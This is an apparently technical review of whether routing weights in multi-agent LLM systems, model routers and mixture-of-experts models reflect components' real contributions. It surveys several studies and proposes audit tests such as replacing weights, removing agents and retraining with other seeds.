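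| Role | Calls per task with MetaGPT | Calls per task with the trained router |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Architect | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Tester | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Product manager | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Project manager | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.44 |
| Tasks solved | 85.9% | 87.1% |

The router seldom called the two managers, yet the system solved about as many tasks as MetaGPT did with all its roles present. This suggests that the managers had little to offer on most of these short programming tasks, which fits their low call counts. However, MetaGPT also passes messages between roles differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the managers. It also provides no basis for ranking the contributions of the agents that did run. The engineer's 0.69 calls per task might reflect a large contribution, or the router might simply have learned to start with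 the engineer.

### Image encoders with lopsided weights

*LaMER* (Chang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a phrase, such as "the man in the red shirt", and finds the matching object in a picture. The system contains no LLM agents, so it is only an analogy, but it has a router and components with different strengths, and the paper reports accuracy for different combinations of them. An object detector analyses the picture, and four image encoders analyse it in parallel. Each encoder had been trained for a different purpose, such as matching images with text or finding the edges of objects.

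The router compares the picture and the phrase with each encoder's output and converts the results into four weights with a softmax. The system then combines the outputs:

encoder mix = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

result = (1 − m) × detector output + m × encoder mix

Here m is the largest of the four weights, so the system relies more on the encoders when the router gives one of them a large weight. A final step rescales the result.

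Chang and colleagues publish the weights for eight phrases about two pictures. The EfficientSAM encoder had the highest weight all eight times, averaging 0.49. Its weight ranged from 0.31 to 0.58, so the router responds to the input, but the overall pattern changes little. The four weights in the one case where the system picked the wrong person (0.30, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.05) were so close to those in a case where it was right (0.28, 0.18, 0.50 and 0.04) that nobody could identify the mistake from them.

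The table compares the average weights with two measures of usefulness on RefCOCO+, a dataset whose phrases contain no location words such as "left". The last column shows how many percentage points each encoder added when the researchers built up the system in the order of the rows. The detector alone scored 38.1%.

| Encoder | Average weight | Accuracy alone (%) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
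| DINOv2 | 0.18 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| EfficientSAM | 0.49 | 31.5 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.05 | 29.2 | 3.3 |

The encoder with the highest weight added the least, only a third as much as the encoder with the lowest weight. DINOv2 performed best on its own and added by far the most, but had only the third-highest weight.

The order in which the encoders were added explains part of this, because coming first favours DINOv2 over EfficientSAM, which came third and may overlap with the two encoders before it. The order can't easily explain ConvNeXt's result, since ConvNeXt came last and still added more than the two before it. The contrast is much smaller on RefCOCO, a similar dataset that allows location words, where the last two encoders added only 0.5 and 0.8 points. The average weights also come from just eight phrases, none of them from the RefCOCO+ validation set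 on which the researchers measured the gains.

Another test used the finished system and kept only the encoders with the highest weights for each input.

| Encoders kept | RefCOCO (%) | RefCOCO+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 77.7 | 62.8 |
| Top three | 77.1 | 61.0 |
| Top two | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| Top one | 38.1 | 29.2 |

Accuracy on RefCOCO fell by half when the system used only the encoder with the highest routing weight. Chang and colleagues conclude that the encoders complement each other and that no single one accounts for the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scores 67.2% on RefCOCO without any encoders, and adding the most heavily weighted one should not make the system so much worse.

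The formula suggests another cause for the collapse. If the software rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, a single encoder gets a weight of 1, which makes m equal to 1 and removes the detector's output from the result. With two encoders, the larger weight would typically be about 0.64, leaving the detector a share of 0.36, and accuracy does recover almost completely. The paper doesn't state whether the software rescales the weights. If it does, the collapse mostly reflects the loss of the detector and is poor evidence about the encoders.

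The rows above the collapse give more support to the idea that weights track contribution. Dropping the lowest-weighted encoder reduces the score by 0.6 points on RefCOCO and 1.8 on RefCOCO+, and dropping the two lowest reduces it by 2.2 and 3.5. Low weights therefore identified encoders that the finished system could lose with fairly little effect on its score. To find out whether dropping other encoders would have had even less effect, the researchers would also have had to drop those with the highest weights and keep the rest.

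The large gain from DINOv2 measures what information the encoder can supply, whereas this removal test measures how much the finished system relies on it, so the two results need not conflict. Removal is the fairer comparison for the weights because they belong to the finished system.

In this system, a routing weight can also overstate a component's share of the computation. With average weights, m is 0.49, so the detector's output has a coefficient of 0.51 and EfficientSAM's has 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The detector has the largest coefficient but no routing weight, so it would not appear in a heatmap.

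### Close agreement in simulated games

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence that routing weights track contribution. Its agents, which are not language models, control players or robot limbs in simulated environments, where each agent's movement affects what the others see next. Before the team acts, the system proposes eight plans and predicts the outcome of each. The team then carries out the first step of the best one.

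The predictions come from a network with eight experts that all agents share. Its router mixes information about every agent's observation and action into 32 summaries, and each expert processes four of them. Another set of weights then mixes the processed summaries to predict what each agent will observe next. The weights thus describe how information about one agent reaches the prediction for another.

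Zou and colleagues summarised this as a grid of routing strength, with a cell for every pair of source and target agents. They then changed one agent's action at a time, keeping everything else fixed, and recorded how much the prediction for each agent changed. This gave them a second grid, of influence measured by intervention.

The two grids had a correlation of 0.964 in a game of tag with three agents and 0.926 in a battle with eight. After the researchers put both grids on a common scale, the average difference per cell was 0.053 in tag and 0.146 in the battle. They conclude that the routing captures how the agents' predicted observations depend on one another.

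These correlations are much higher than any in INFORM, and the intervention is sound. But Zou and colleagues report the correlation for only two of the 30 combinations of task and training data they tested. They describe these two as representative, but an average over all 30 would be more convincing.

The correlation between such grids can also easily be high if they include each agent's effect on itself, because an agent's own movement usually has the largest effect on what it sees next. Suppose the routing grid gives each of three agents a value of 0.8 for itself and 0.05 and 0.15 for the other two, and the influence grid keeps the 0.8 but swaps the other two values. The grids then rank every agent's two teammates in opposite order, yet their correlation is 0.97. Calculating the correlation only over pairs of different agents would avoid this problem.

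The influence score also measures only effects on the network's predictions. An agent's action may strongly change the prediction of what a teammate will see without changing which plan the system chooses or how well the team does. Planning improved the average result in 26 of the 30 combinations, so the predictions are useful overall, but this doesn't show that the most strongly connected agents contributed most to the improvement.

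In two robot tasks, Zou and colleagues also switched off one expert at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. They show these increases alongside the weight that each agent gives each expert. Both vary across experts, but the paper doesn't calculate whether switching off the experts with more weight raised the error more. That calculation would have tested more directly whether routing weights track contribution, because it concerns the components that the router selects.

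### What the systems with better agreement have in common

The three systems differ in too many ways to attribute the results to any single feature with certainty, but the differences fit what one would expect from the formulas.

In MA-WAM, the weights multiply the information passed between agents. If the router gives almost no weight to a source, little of that source's information can reach the prediction for another agent. LaMER also multiplies outputs by weights, but its detector bypasses the weights. In INFORM, the weights only decide which agent acts next, after which the agents influence one another through text. A message from an agent with a low weight enters the next prompt in full.

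The studies also differ in how many steps separate the weight from the effect. Zou and colleagues measured influence within a single step, on the same prediction that the weights help to compute. An LLM's message may pass through several other agents before the final answer, each of which can ignore, correct or repeat it. The relationship between weight and effect presumably weakens at every step, although none of the three papers measured this.

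Overlap between components also affects whether weights track contribution. INFORM's three agents are identical, and LaMER's encoders all describe the same picture, so the router in either system can move weight from one component to another without much effect on the result. In MA-WAM, each agent has its own position and action, which no other agent can supply. A system whose agents have access to different documents or tools would resemble MA-WAM in this respect more than a system of ten general-purpose models would.

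Finally, training can make the weights reflect things other than usefulness. INFORM's router is trained on a sum of eight objectives, only one of which rewards correct answers. Others reward it for similarity to the output of a larger model, for passing between two agents equally often in both directions and for keeping the sequence short. Training also reduces the number of active agents from ten to one, so some of the concentration on a few agents comes from the schedule the developers chose. LaMER's training includes a penalty that pushes each encoder's average weight towards 0.25. MA-WAM has a similar penalty, but it applies only to a separate set of experts that predict rewards, not to the weights that Zou and colleagues compared with influence.

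A cleaner comparison would keep the agents fixed and change only how the system uses the weights. For example, a developer could give the same questions to the same ten LLMs and combine their answers in two ways, once by weighted vote and once through an aggregator LLM that sees the weights in its prompt. If the explanation above is right, the weights should match the effects of removing each agent more closely in the vote than with the aggregator. Replacing two of the agents with copies of a third should also weaken the match in both versions.

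## What does the router respond to when it sets the weights?

A routing weight helps determine which agents run, whether or not it tracks an agent's contribution to the answer, so that choice needs its own explanation. In the tenancy example, the router may have given the law agent a weight of 0.67 because it detected a legal question, or only because the question contained the word "landlord". It may also favour the law agent because that agent is cheap to run, or give it a high weight for almost every question. A heatmap would look the same in all four cases.

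Researchers can separate these causes by changing one feature of the input at a time and observing the router's choice. Most of their experiments test routers that choose among general-purpose LLMs of different strength and price. Such a router should respond to whether a question needs a stronger model, so sensitivity to topic can be a fault. However, a router that chooses between a law agent and an arithmetic agent is meant to respond to topic.

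### Topic and wording

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* tested RouteLLM's routers on easy questions that a weak model could answer as well as GPT-4o. The main router sent GPT-4o all of the simple arithmetic and programming exercises and 99.8% of the easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A router that responds to difficulty would have sent most of these questions to the weak model. The main router also sent GPT-4o only 4% of a set of harmful requests, although the weak model in that test complied with all of them and GPT-4o refused them in their plain form.

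The researchers then added mathematical or programming keywords to questions about writing, science and role-play that had gone to the weak model, which changed 98% of the decisions on average. The paper doesn't list the keywords, so some of the edited questions may have become real requests for mathematics or code. If most did not, a few words were enough to change the router's decision regardless of the rest of the question.

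A question's topic can also affect routing more than its need for the strong model does, even when nobody edits the question. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) compares questions on sensitive subjects, such as psychology, with other questions of similar length. RouteLLM sent the psychology questions to the strong model 42 percentage points less often than the other questions. The gap would have been 8.5 points for a router with the same budget that knew in advance where the strong model would do better. Across two routers and four groups of subjects, the actual gaps were 13 to 42 points, compared with 1 to 11 for a router with that advance knowledge.

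In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes. They paraphrased questions, altered the grammar, swapped in synonyms and added typos, then counted how often each router still chose the same model. They describe stability as uniformly low for commercial routers and several academic ones. A paraphrase has the same topic and difficulty as the original, so a different choice must come from the wording or from randomness in the router. RouteLLM ranked first for stability, but it chooses between only two models, and a router that always picked the same model would get a perfect score.

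If the router is an LLM, knowing the topic may not help it. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, describing the type of programming task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed its score, but giving it statistics on past performance raised the score. A fixed rule that picked the model with the best past results on each task type scored only 0.24 points less than the LLM with those statistics, so the LLM's own judgement added little. The chosen model's past success on similar tasks may be the best explanation for many of the LLM's choices.

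### Why a router can seem blind to difficulty

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 benchmark questions. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of 26 models that got it wrong and checked whether harder questions went to more capable models. Their measure, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, works like Kendall's τ but ignores tied pairs. The highest value was 0.18, which means the harder question went to the more capable model in about 59% of untied pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

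The benchmark a question came from predicted the router's choice much better than the question's difficulty did. The association between benchmark and choice was between 0.36 and 0.79 in 13 of the 14 settings, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Within a single benchmark, difficulty usually had no detectable relationship with the chosen model's ability.

A weak relationship with difficulty isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because the hardest questions are not the ones where a strong model helps most. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse tests, gives the probability of a correct answer as

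P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose a strong model has an ability of 2 and a weak one has an ability of 0.

| Difficulty of the question | Strong model correct | Weak model correct | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

A router that maximises accuracy on a limited budget should send the question of medium difficulty to the strong model and treat the hardest one like the easiest. Wang and colleagues derive the same result and attribute it to the usual way of scoring routers, which rewards this behaviour. They would prefer that routers send the hardest questions to the strongest model, but acknowledge that this is a judgement about what users want.

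The commercial routers probably didn't track this gain well either, since none of them did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. But the researchers think the selection of models available to each router is the more likely cause, so this comparison is only weak evidence about how the routers respond to a question.

### Price and habit

A routing weight can also be low purely because of price. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, train a router to predict

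utility = answer quality − λ × cost

where quality ranges from 0 to 1 and λ determines how much cost matters. On their test set, GPT-4 cost an average of 0.33 cents per question. At their middle setting, λ is 1,000 per dollar, so GPT-4's average penalty is 3.3, while that of the small model Mistral-7B is 0.14. At these average costs, GPT-4 has a lower utility than Mistral-7B even on a question that only GPT-4 can answer. No feature of the question could then explain GPT-4's low score.

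In five of Wang and colleagues' 14 settings, questions with longer expected answers tended to go to cheaper models, although these questions were usually harder. Providers charge by the token, so a router with a cost penalty saves the most by avoiding an expensive model when the answer will be long.

Agrawal and Gupta also write in their discussion, without giving figures, that routers that ignore cost often send nearly every question to one strong model, such as GPT-4. Their own router didn't do this when they set λ to zero. Running it on the test set cost $5.78, compared with $17.24 for GPT-4 alone, so it must have sent many questions to other models.

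*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of such a tendency. It compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that routers chose the models with the best overall record far more often than the rest. This preference hardly changed on hard questions, which only a few models answered correctly, even though those correct answers were spread more evenly across the models. A high weight can therefore reflect a model's general record more than anything in the question.

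The same study found that routers with almost equal accuracy could disagree on up to 70% of questions. On the benchmark with the most disagreement, a typical pair of routers differed in accuracy by only 0.27 points. When two routers disagreed, their chosen models were both right or both wrong about 90% of the time. For many questions, then, neither model is a better choice than the other, and the router's choice depends on incidental details of its design or training. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* likewise attributes routing collapse to scores so close that small prediction errors determine the choice.

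The scores can also depend on prompt length. The routers in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* sent almost everything to one small model, and the number of characters and tokens in the prompt influenced their predictions more than any other features.

### When agents score themselves

In some systems, each agent states how confident it is and the most confident one speaks next, without a separate scoring network. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited such a system on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Three copies of the language model gpt-oss-120b discussed each problem. In every round, each agent privately gave an answer and a confidence score, and the agent with the highest score then wrote a public message.

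Across the whole dataset, a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one in about 72% of comparisons. But the agents were overconfident, with an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 52%. The researchers adjusted the scores using how often answers with a given score were right on other problems, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27.8 to 0.8 points. This makes a score easier to interpret as a probability, but it largely preserves the order of the scores, so it would rarely change which agent speaks.

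The choice of speaker mattered surprisingly little. The table covers the 9,653 decisions in which at least one agent had given a usable answer.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 49.7% |
| Random choice | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.1% |
| Trained router | 49.9% |
| Perfect choice among the agents' answers | 54.9% |

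The agents were copies of the same model and usually succeeded or failed together, so only 1,184 of the 11,122 decisions offered both a correct and a wrong answer. In those cases, confidence was higher for the correct answer only slightly more often than chance (0.57, compared with 0.5).

The trained router predicted correctness better than the confidence scores did, in 81% of comparisons versus 72%, but it was no better at choosing a speaker. Its most useful input was the discussion round number, which is the same for every agent in that round. A score can therefore predict well whether an answer is right without being a good reason to prefer one agent over another.

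With a different model, Gemma 4, the confidence scores were close to useless or misleading. Correct answers had the higher confidence in 54% of comparisons in one test and 44% in the other, and choosing the most confident agent was 5.6 and 11.2 points worse, respectively, than choosing at random.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the chosen agent did not always give the answer it had rated. With gpt-oss-120b on the mathematics problems, its public answer was different in 20.4% of cases, usually because it had generated a new one. If a log shows that the system chose an agent for its 90% confidence, that confidence may therefore apply to an answer the agent never gave publicly.

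### Why experts often lack a topic

In a mixture-of-experts model, nobody assigns the experts a job. The router has a vector rᵢ for each expert and multiplies it by the vector x that represents the current token in its context:

scoreᵢ = rᵢ · x

Because x is roughly a sum of contributions from the token itself and from all earlier layers, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could divide each score into one part per contribution in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*. In the open model OLMoE, the parts that came directly from the tokens grouped largely by part of speech. Their influence fell rapidly in deeper layers, where the outputs of earlier experts usually mattered most. A word's grammar as well as its topic can therefore affect routing, and a heatmap of one layer doesn't show the earlier processing that produced the scores.

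*RouterInterp* tries to describe in plain language what each expert receives. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representations into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its 20 features would all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have some thematic focus but cover many unrelated subjects.

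A language model then wrote a description of each expert from passages that activated both the expert and its features. The researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict when the expert would run. The average score for gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens that each expert tended to receive. Descriptions that list several subjects per expert therefore predict the routing better, but they are still far from complete.

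One reason for the mixture is that text contains far more subjects than a layer has experts. A layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts, so some subjects must share one. *RouterInterp* argues that unrelated subjects share an expert more easily because they rarely appear together and so interfere less.

### What balancing does to the weights

The usual training penalty for uneven use of the experts, called a load-balancing penalty, can also work against a single topic per expert:

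penalty = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average weight. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it sends everything to one. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router can keep the penalty low only by spreading each subject over many experts. *RouterInterp* suggests this is a second reason for the mixture. The argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should contain many subjects.

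In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) found that the penalty also changes the router. Without the penalty, a token changes only the router vectors of the experts that process it, and it changes those experts' input weights along the same direction. A router vector therefore becomes a summary of the tokens its expert has received. They call this link between router and expert "geometric coupling".

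In three models, a higher routing score went with a stronger response from the expert's internal units. The researchers also removed the part of x that lies along the router vector from the selected experts' input, without changing which experts were selected or their weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this increased the prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing another direction that the same experts use typically did. The router therefore responds to some of the information that the expert needs, so its scores are not arbitrary. But an expert's strong response to its input doesn't show how much its output contributes to the answer.

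The penalty weakens this link because it makes every token change every router vector, including those of experts that never processed the token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the experts. Across layers, the average cosine similarity between router vectors ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 in the model with the penalty and from 0.13 to 0.32 in the model without it. When the vectors are more alike, the differences between the scores are less informative about what distinguishes one expert from another.

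The model without the penalty instead added a bias to the scores when the router selected experts, but left it out of the weights. Suppose two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.8 and biases of −0.1 and +0.2. The router selects the expert with the lower score, and an auditor who saw only the scores or weights couldn't tell why.

Unlike such an expert, a named agent has an intended topic, but no shared training links a high score to a strong response from the agent. Developers can use the name to form a testable hypothesis, such as that a legal agent's weight rises with the legal content of a question, whereas researchers studying an unnamed expert first have to derive one from data.

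Balancing could still make an agent's name misleading. Suppose 70% of questions are legal and the router chooses one of three agents for each question. If training forces the router to use the agents equally, the law agent can handle only a third of all questions, so more than half of the legal ones must go to other agents.

### Routing through concepts that people can edit

Some researchers design routers so that people can read the reasons for a choice. *Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) chooses among 16 LLMs for programming-related questions in two steps. A concept network predicts properties of the question, such as task type, programming language, required software libraries and complexity. A selection network then picks an LLM using only these properties.

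The concepts faithfully explain the selection step by design, because the selection network has no other information about the question. The researchers also train that network on the true concept labels, not on the concept network's predictions, so it cannot learn hidden signals in those predictions that would make the concepts' names misleading.

This readability comes with little loss of accuracy. The researchers compared Routesplain with an ordinary opaque network at 20 levels of sensitivity to cost. The opaque network was significantly more accurate at three levels, including the one that ignored cost, and Routesplain was significantly more accurate at one.

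To test whether the concepts control the choice, the researchers created pairs of artificial concept lists that differed only in the programming language. Changing the language raised the probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language by an average of 37 percentage points. In other experiments, they removed a group of concepts and retrained the router, or replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. The table shows the results without a cost penalty, a setting in which the standard router was 62.27% accurate.

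| Concepts | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 61.45% | 66.32% |
| Programming language | 60.43% | 62.27% |
| Libraries | 61.69% | 62.26% |
| Type of task | 62.27% | 62.30% |

Štorek and colleagues conclude that errors in estimating complexity are the main obstacle to better routing. But they define complexity as the share of LLMs that failed on the question, so its true value contains part of the result the router has to predict. The gain of 4 points therefore probably overstates what a better estimate could achieve. A user also can't easily correct the value, because nobody can tell from reading a question how many of 16 models will fail on it.

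The programming-language test changed the concept directly, so it doesn't show that the router would respond the same way to a real question about PHP rewritten for Rust. The concept network is also opaque, so Routesplain can show that the network rated a question as complex, but not why.

LLMRank uses readable features too, such as the type of task and the knowledge required, and its developers offer feature attributions as explanations. However, its network combines these features with a vector representation of the whole text, so attributions to the readable features leave out the vector's effect on the routing.

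### Routing by ability and difficulty

IRT-Router, which Song, Huang and colleagues published in 2025, builds on item response theory. It predicts whether each LLM will answer a question correctly from the LLM's abilities and the question's characteristics, then takes cost into account. Instead of a single ability, a multidimensional version of the formula uses several:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − difficulty)

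Here each θ is one of the LLM's abilities, and each a is how much the question depends on that ability. An operator can read the result as a reason, for example that a question is too difficult for the cheaper model.

The evidence on IRT-Router's accuracy is mixed. In Lu and colleagues' study of 21 methods, two versions of it averaged 72.4% and 73.6%, compared with 76.5% for a simple neural network and 77.0% for the best method. But one version came first in their earlier RouterArena ranking, which combines accuracy and cost. RouterArena let each academic router use the models from its original paper, so a router could score well because it had better models to choose from. The later study is the fairer comparison of routing methods because it gave every router the same models.

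The formula shows exactly how ability and difficulty produce a score, but those names may overstate what the quantities measure. In the RouterArena test with reworded questions, two versions of IRT-Router ranked seventh and tenth of 11 for stability. Rewording a question shouldn't change its difficulty, so the router's estimate of difficulty probably depends partly on wording.

The separate abilities are also hard to interpret. Unless the developer fixes their meaning, rotating the ability vectors and the question vectors together changes no predictions, so no individual ability has a unique meaning. Separate abilities may also explain little that a single ability doesn't. When Wang and colleagues added eight dimensions to the single-ability formula for their 26 models, the average prediction error fell only from 0.27 to 0.24.

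Both routers explain only the choice of a model, which is made before that model writes anything. In the tenancy example, a readable router could show that it identified the question as tenancy law and therefore called the law agent, but not whether the agent reported the correct three-month limit or whether the aggregator used that report to reach the figure of 2,700 euros.

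## Which tests should routing weights pass, and how are they run?

Seven tests can establish what a system's routing weights explain. The first takes the least work, and an early result can make a later test unnecessary. For example, if the program never gives the weights to the aggregator, there is no need to test whether the aggregator follows them.

The auditor needs a fixed set of questions and a log of every run that records the weights, the agents that ran, their reports and the final answer. It also helps to write down in advance which result would refute the claim, because almost any heatmap can be given a sensible-sounding interpretation afterwards.

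### Trace the weight through the program

The auditor searches the code for every place that uses a weight. A weight may switch an agent on, multiply its output, appear in the aggregator's prompt or be used only to draw a heatmap. Some uses are easy to miss, so the auditor also changes one weight by hand, say from 0.6 to 0.5, and compares everything that happens afterwards. If the same agents run and the aggregator receives exactly the same input, the change can't have affected the answer.

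To test whether the weights explain which agents ran, the auditor recomputes every logged choice from the weights and the selection rule. The auditor then measures the share of choices that match the log, which should be 100% apart from random draws. If the rule selects the law agent but the log shows the search agent, something else affected the choice, such as a limit on the law agent's workload, so the weights alone don't explain it.

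The auditor should also record what stays fixed in each later test. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes this point about single models, where an explanation may hold an internal decision, such as expert routing, constant. Removing the law agent while keeping the other agents the same measures a different effect from removing it and letting the router pick a replacement, so a result for one effect can't refute a claim about the other.

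### Repeat the runs with nothing changed

LLMs can respond differently to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's produced distinct outputs at this setting. Many such differences affect only the wording, but *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, cites earlier findings that accuracy can vary by a few points between runs. Reasoning models vary most because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

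The measure here is how many final answers change between identical runs. Most changes come from questions on which the aggregator is nearly undecided. If it gives one answer with probability p and another the rest of the time, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 9.5% for p = 0.95. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern for individual tokens. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 showed almost no variation.

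One repeat is not enough, because the number of changed answers varies between repeats. If 12 of 400 answers change, the standard error of that count is about 3.4. Five or more repeats give a much better baseline. Rerunning only the aggregator on the agents' saved reports shows how much of the variation comes from the aggregator and how much from the agents.

Repeat runs mainly provide the baseline for the later tests, but they can also refute the claim that a heatmap of a single run shows a stable judgement by the router. If the router is an LLM or takes the agents' outputs as input, its weights may change between identical runs.

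### Replace the weights

If the size of the weights affects the answers, then replacing them should change more answers than a repeat run does. There are three useful replacements:

- **Uniform weights** give every agent the same number, which removes all the information in the weights.
- **Shuffled weights** keep the numbers but assign them to different agents, so the law agent's 0.67 might go to the search agent.
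- **Random weights** are new numbers, which may include combinations the router would never produce.

The auditor can also swap complete sets of weights between questions. This largely preserves each agent's average weight, so it tests only whether adapting the weights to each question matters.

If none of the replacements changes more answers than a repeat run, there is no sign that the weights influence the answers. If many more answers change, the weights do affect them, but an agent with twice the weight doesn't necessarily have twice the influence. The aggregator might just use the answer from the agent with the highest weight, regardless of the other weights.

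When the weights also select the agents, replacing the weights mixes the effect of changing the numbers with the effect of changing which agents run. The auditor should therefore run one test that changes only the numbers and keeps the same agents, and another that lets the selection change too. The result can also depend on which weights the auditor replaces. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, equal probabilities hurt performance most on MMLU, while fixing the order of the agents hurt it most on HumanEval.

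### Remove the top agents, then keep only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for explanations that highlight part of a text:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | highlighted part alone)

Here "answer" means the model's original answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the highlighted part should make the model less confident in that answer. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because the highlighted part alone should support the answer almost as well as the whole text.

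For a multi-agent system, the reports of the agents with the highest weights take the place of the highlighted text. Many aggregators don't give a probability for their answer, but the auditor can estimate one from repeated runs. In the tenancy example, the aggregator rejected the landlord's demand in 19 of 20 runs with the law agent's report and in 9 of 20 with a neutral one. Suppose it also rejects the demand in 16 of 20 runs when it receives only the law agent's report. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

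The aggregator may also know the answer without any reports. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited comprehensiveness for all the methods it compared, because the LLM could fill gaps with knowledge from its training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore measure how much of the input's effect the selected part preserves:

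share preserved = (score with the selected part − score with no input) / (score with the whole input − score with no input)

If the aggregator rejects the demand in 8 of 20 runs with no reports, the law agent's report preserves (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 73%, of the reports' effect.

These scores mean little without a comparison, since removing almost any text can lower a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore include random highlights. The table shows some of their results for attention weights, averaged over highlights that cover 1% to 50% of the text.

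| Task | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

Highlights based on attention were clearly better than random ones on film reviews but hardly better on fact-checking. On e-SNLI, keeping the words with the most attention preserved the answer less well than keeping random words.

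The auditor should likewise compare the effect of removing the agents with the highest weights with the effect of removing every other group of the same size. There are only three possible groups when one of three agents is removed, and 45 when two of ten are. The auditor should also check the length of the agents' reports, because an agent that writes 500 words may seem more important than one that writes 20 just because removing it changes the prompt more.

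The claim that highly weighted agents shape the answers fails if removing them affects the answers no more than removing other agents does. The direction of the effect also matters, and it can be checked here as Liu and colleagues checked it for attention. If the original answer becomes more likely without the most highly weighted agent, that agent's report counted against that answer.

Tests should measure the effect on the answer, not on the router. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the agent with the largest gradient in each task, the routing changed far more on GSM8K than on HumanEval, but accuracy fell less, by 2.3 points compared with 3.4.

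### Compare the ranking by weight with the ranking by contribution

A stronger claim is that agents with higher weights contribute more. To test it, the auditor ranks the agents by average weight and again by contribution, measured by removal loss or Shapley value, then calculates the rank correlation between the two. The claim fails if the correlation is near zero or negative and there are enough agents to make the result meaningful.

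Routing weights can correlate strongly with agents' contributions over the whole dataset and still be useless for individual questions. An agent might have both the highest average weight and the largest average contribution, even though its weight on each question is unrelated to whether it is needed there. The auditor should therefore also check, for each agent separately, whether removing it changes more answers on questions where its weight was high than on questions where its weight was low.

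Measuring contributions separately for each question takes many runs. With three agents, each question needs four versions of the input, one with all the reports and three with one report missing. Running each version 20 times for 400 questions takes 32,000 aggregator calls. Noise in the measured contributions also limits how well the weights can correlate with them. If two measurements of the same contributions correlate at 0.73, as in the C3 experiment on replacing messages, even weights that perfectly matched the true contributions would correlate with either measurement at only about 0.85, the square root of 0.73.

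### Retrain the router with other seeds

A random seed determines a router's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Suppose a developer trains five routers that differ only in their seeds. All are about 75% accurate, but on the tenancy question they give the law agent weights of 0.67, 0.35, 0.58, 0.22 and 0.61. The weight of 0.67 therefore depends as much on the seed as on the question.

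A simple measure compares how much an agent's weight varies between seeds for the same question with how much it varies between questions for the same seed. If it varies as much between seeds as between questions, the claim that the weight reflects what the question needs is not credible. The weight can still explain the choice made by the router that produced it, because that router used it. The auditor should also compare which agents are chosen under each seed, since the same agents may run even when the weights differ.

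Retraining takes a lot of computation, especially when every training example requires calls to several LLMs. Wiegreffe and Pinter applied the same idea to attention by training a network eight times. Retraining would also strengthen the evidence from Ghosh and colleagues' ten agents, because the correlations come from successive stages of a single training run.

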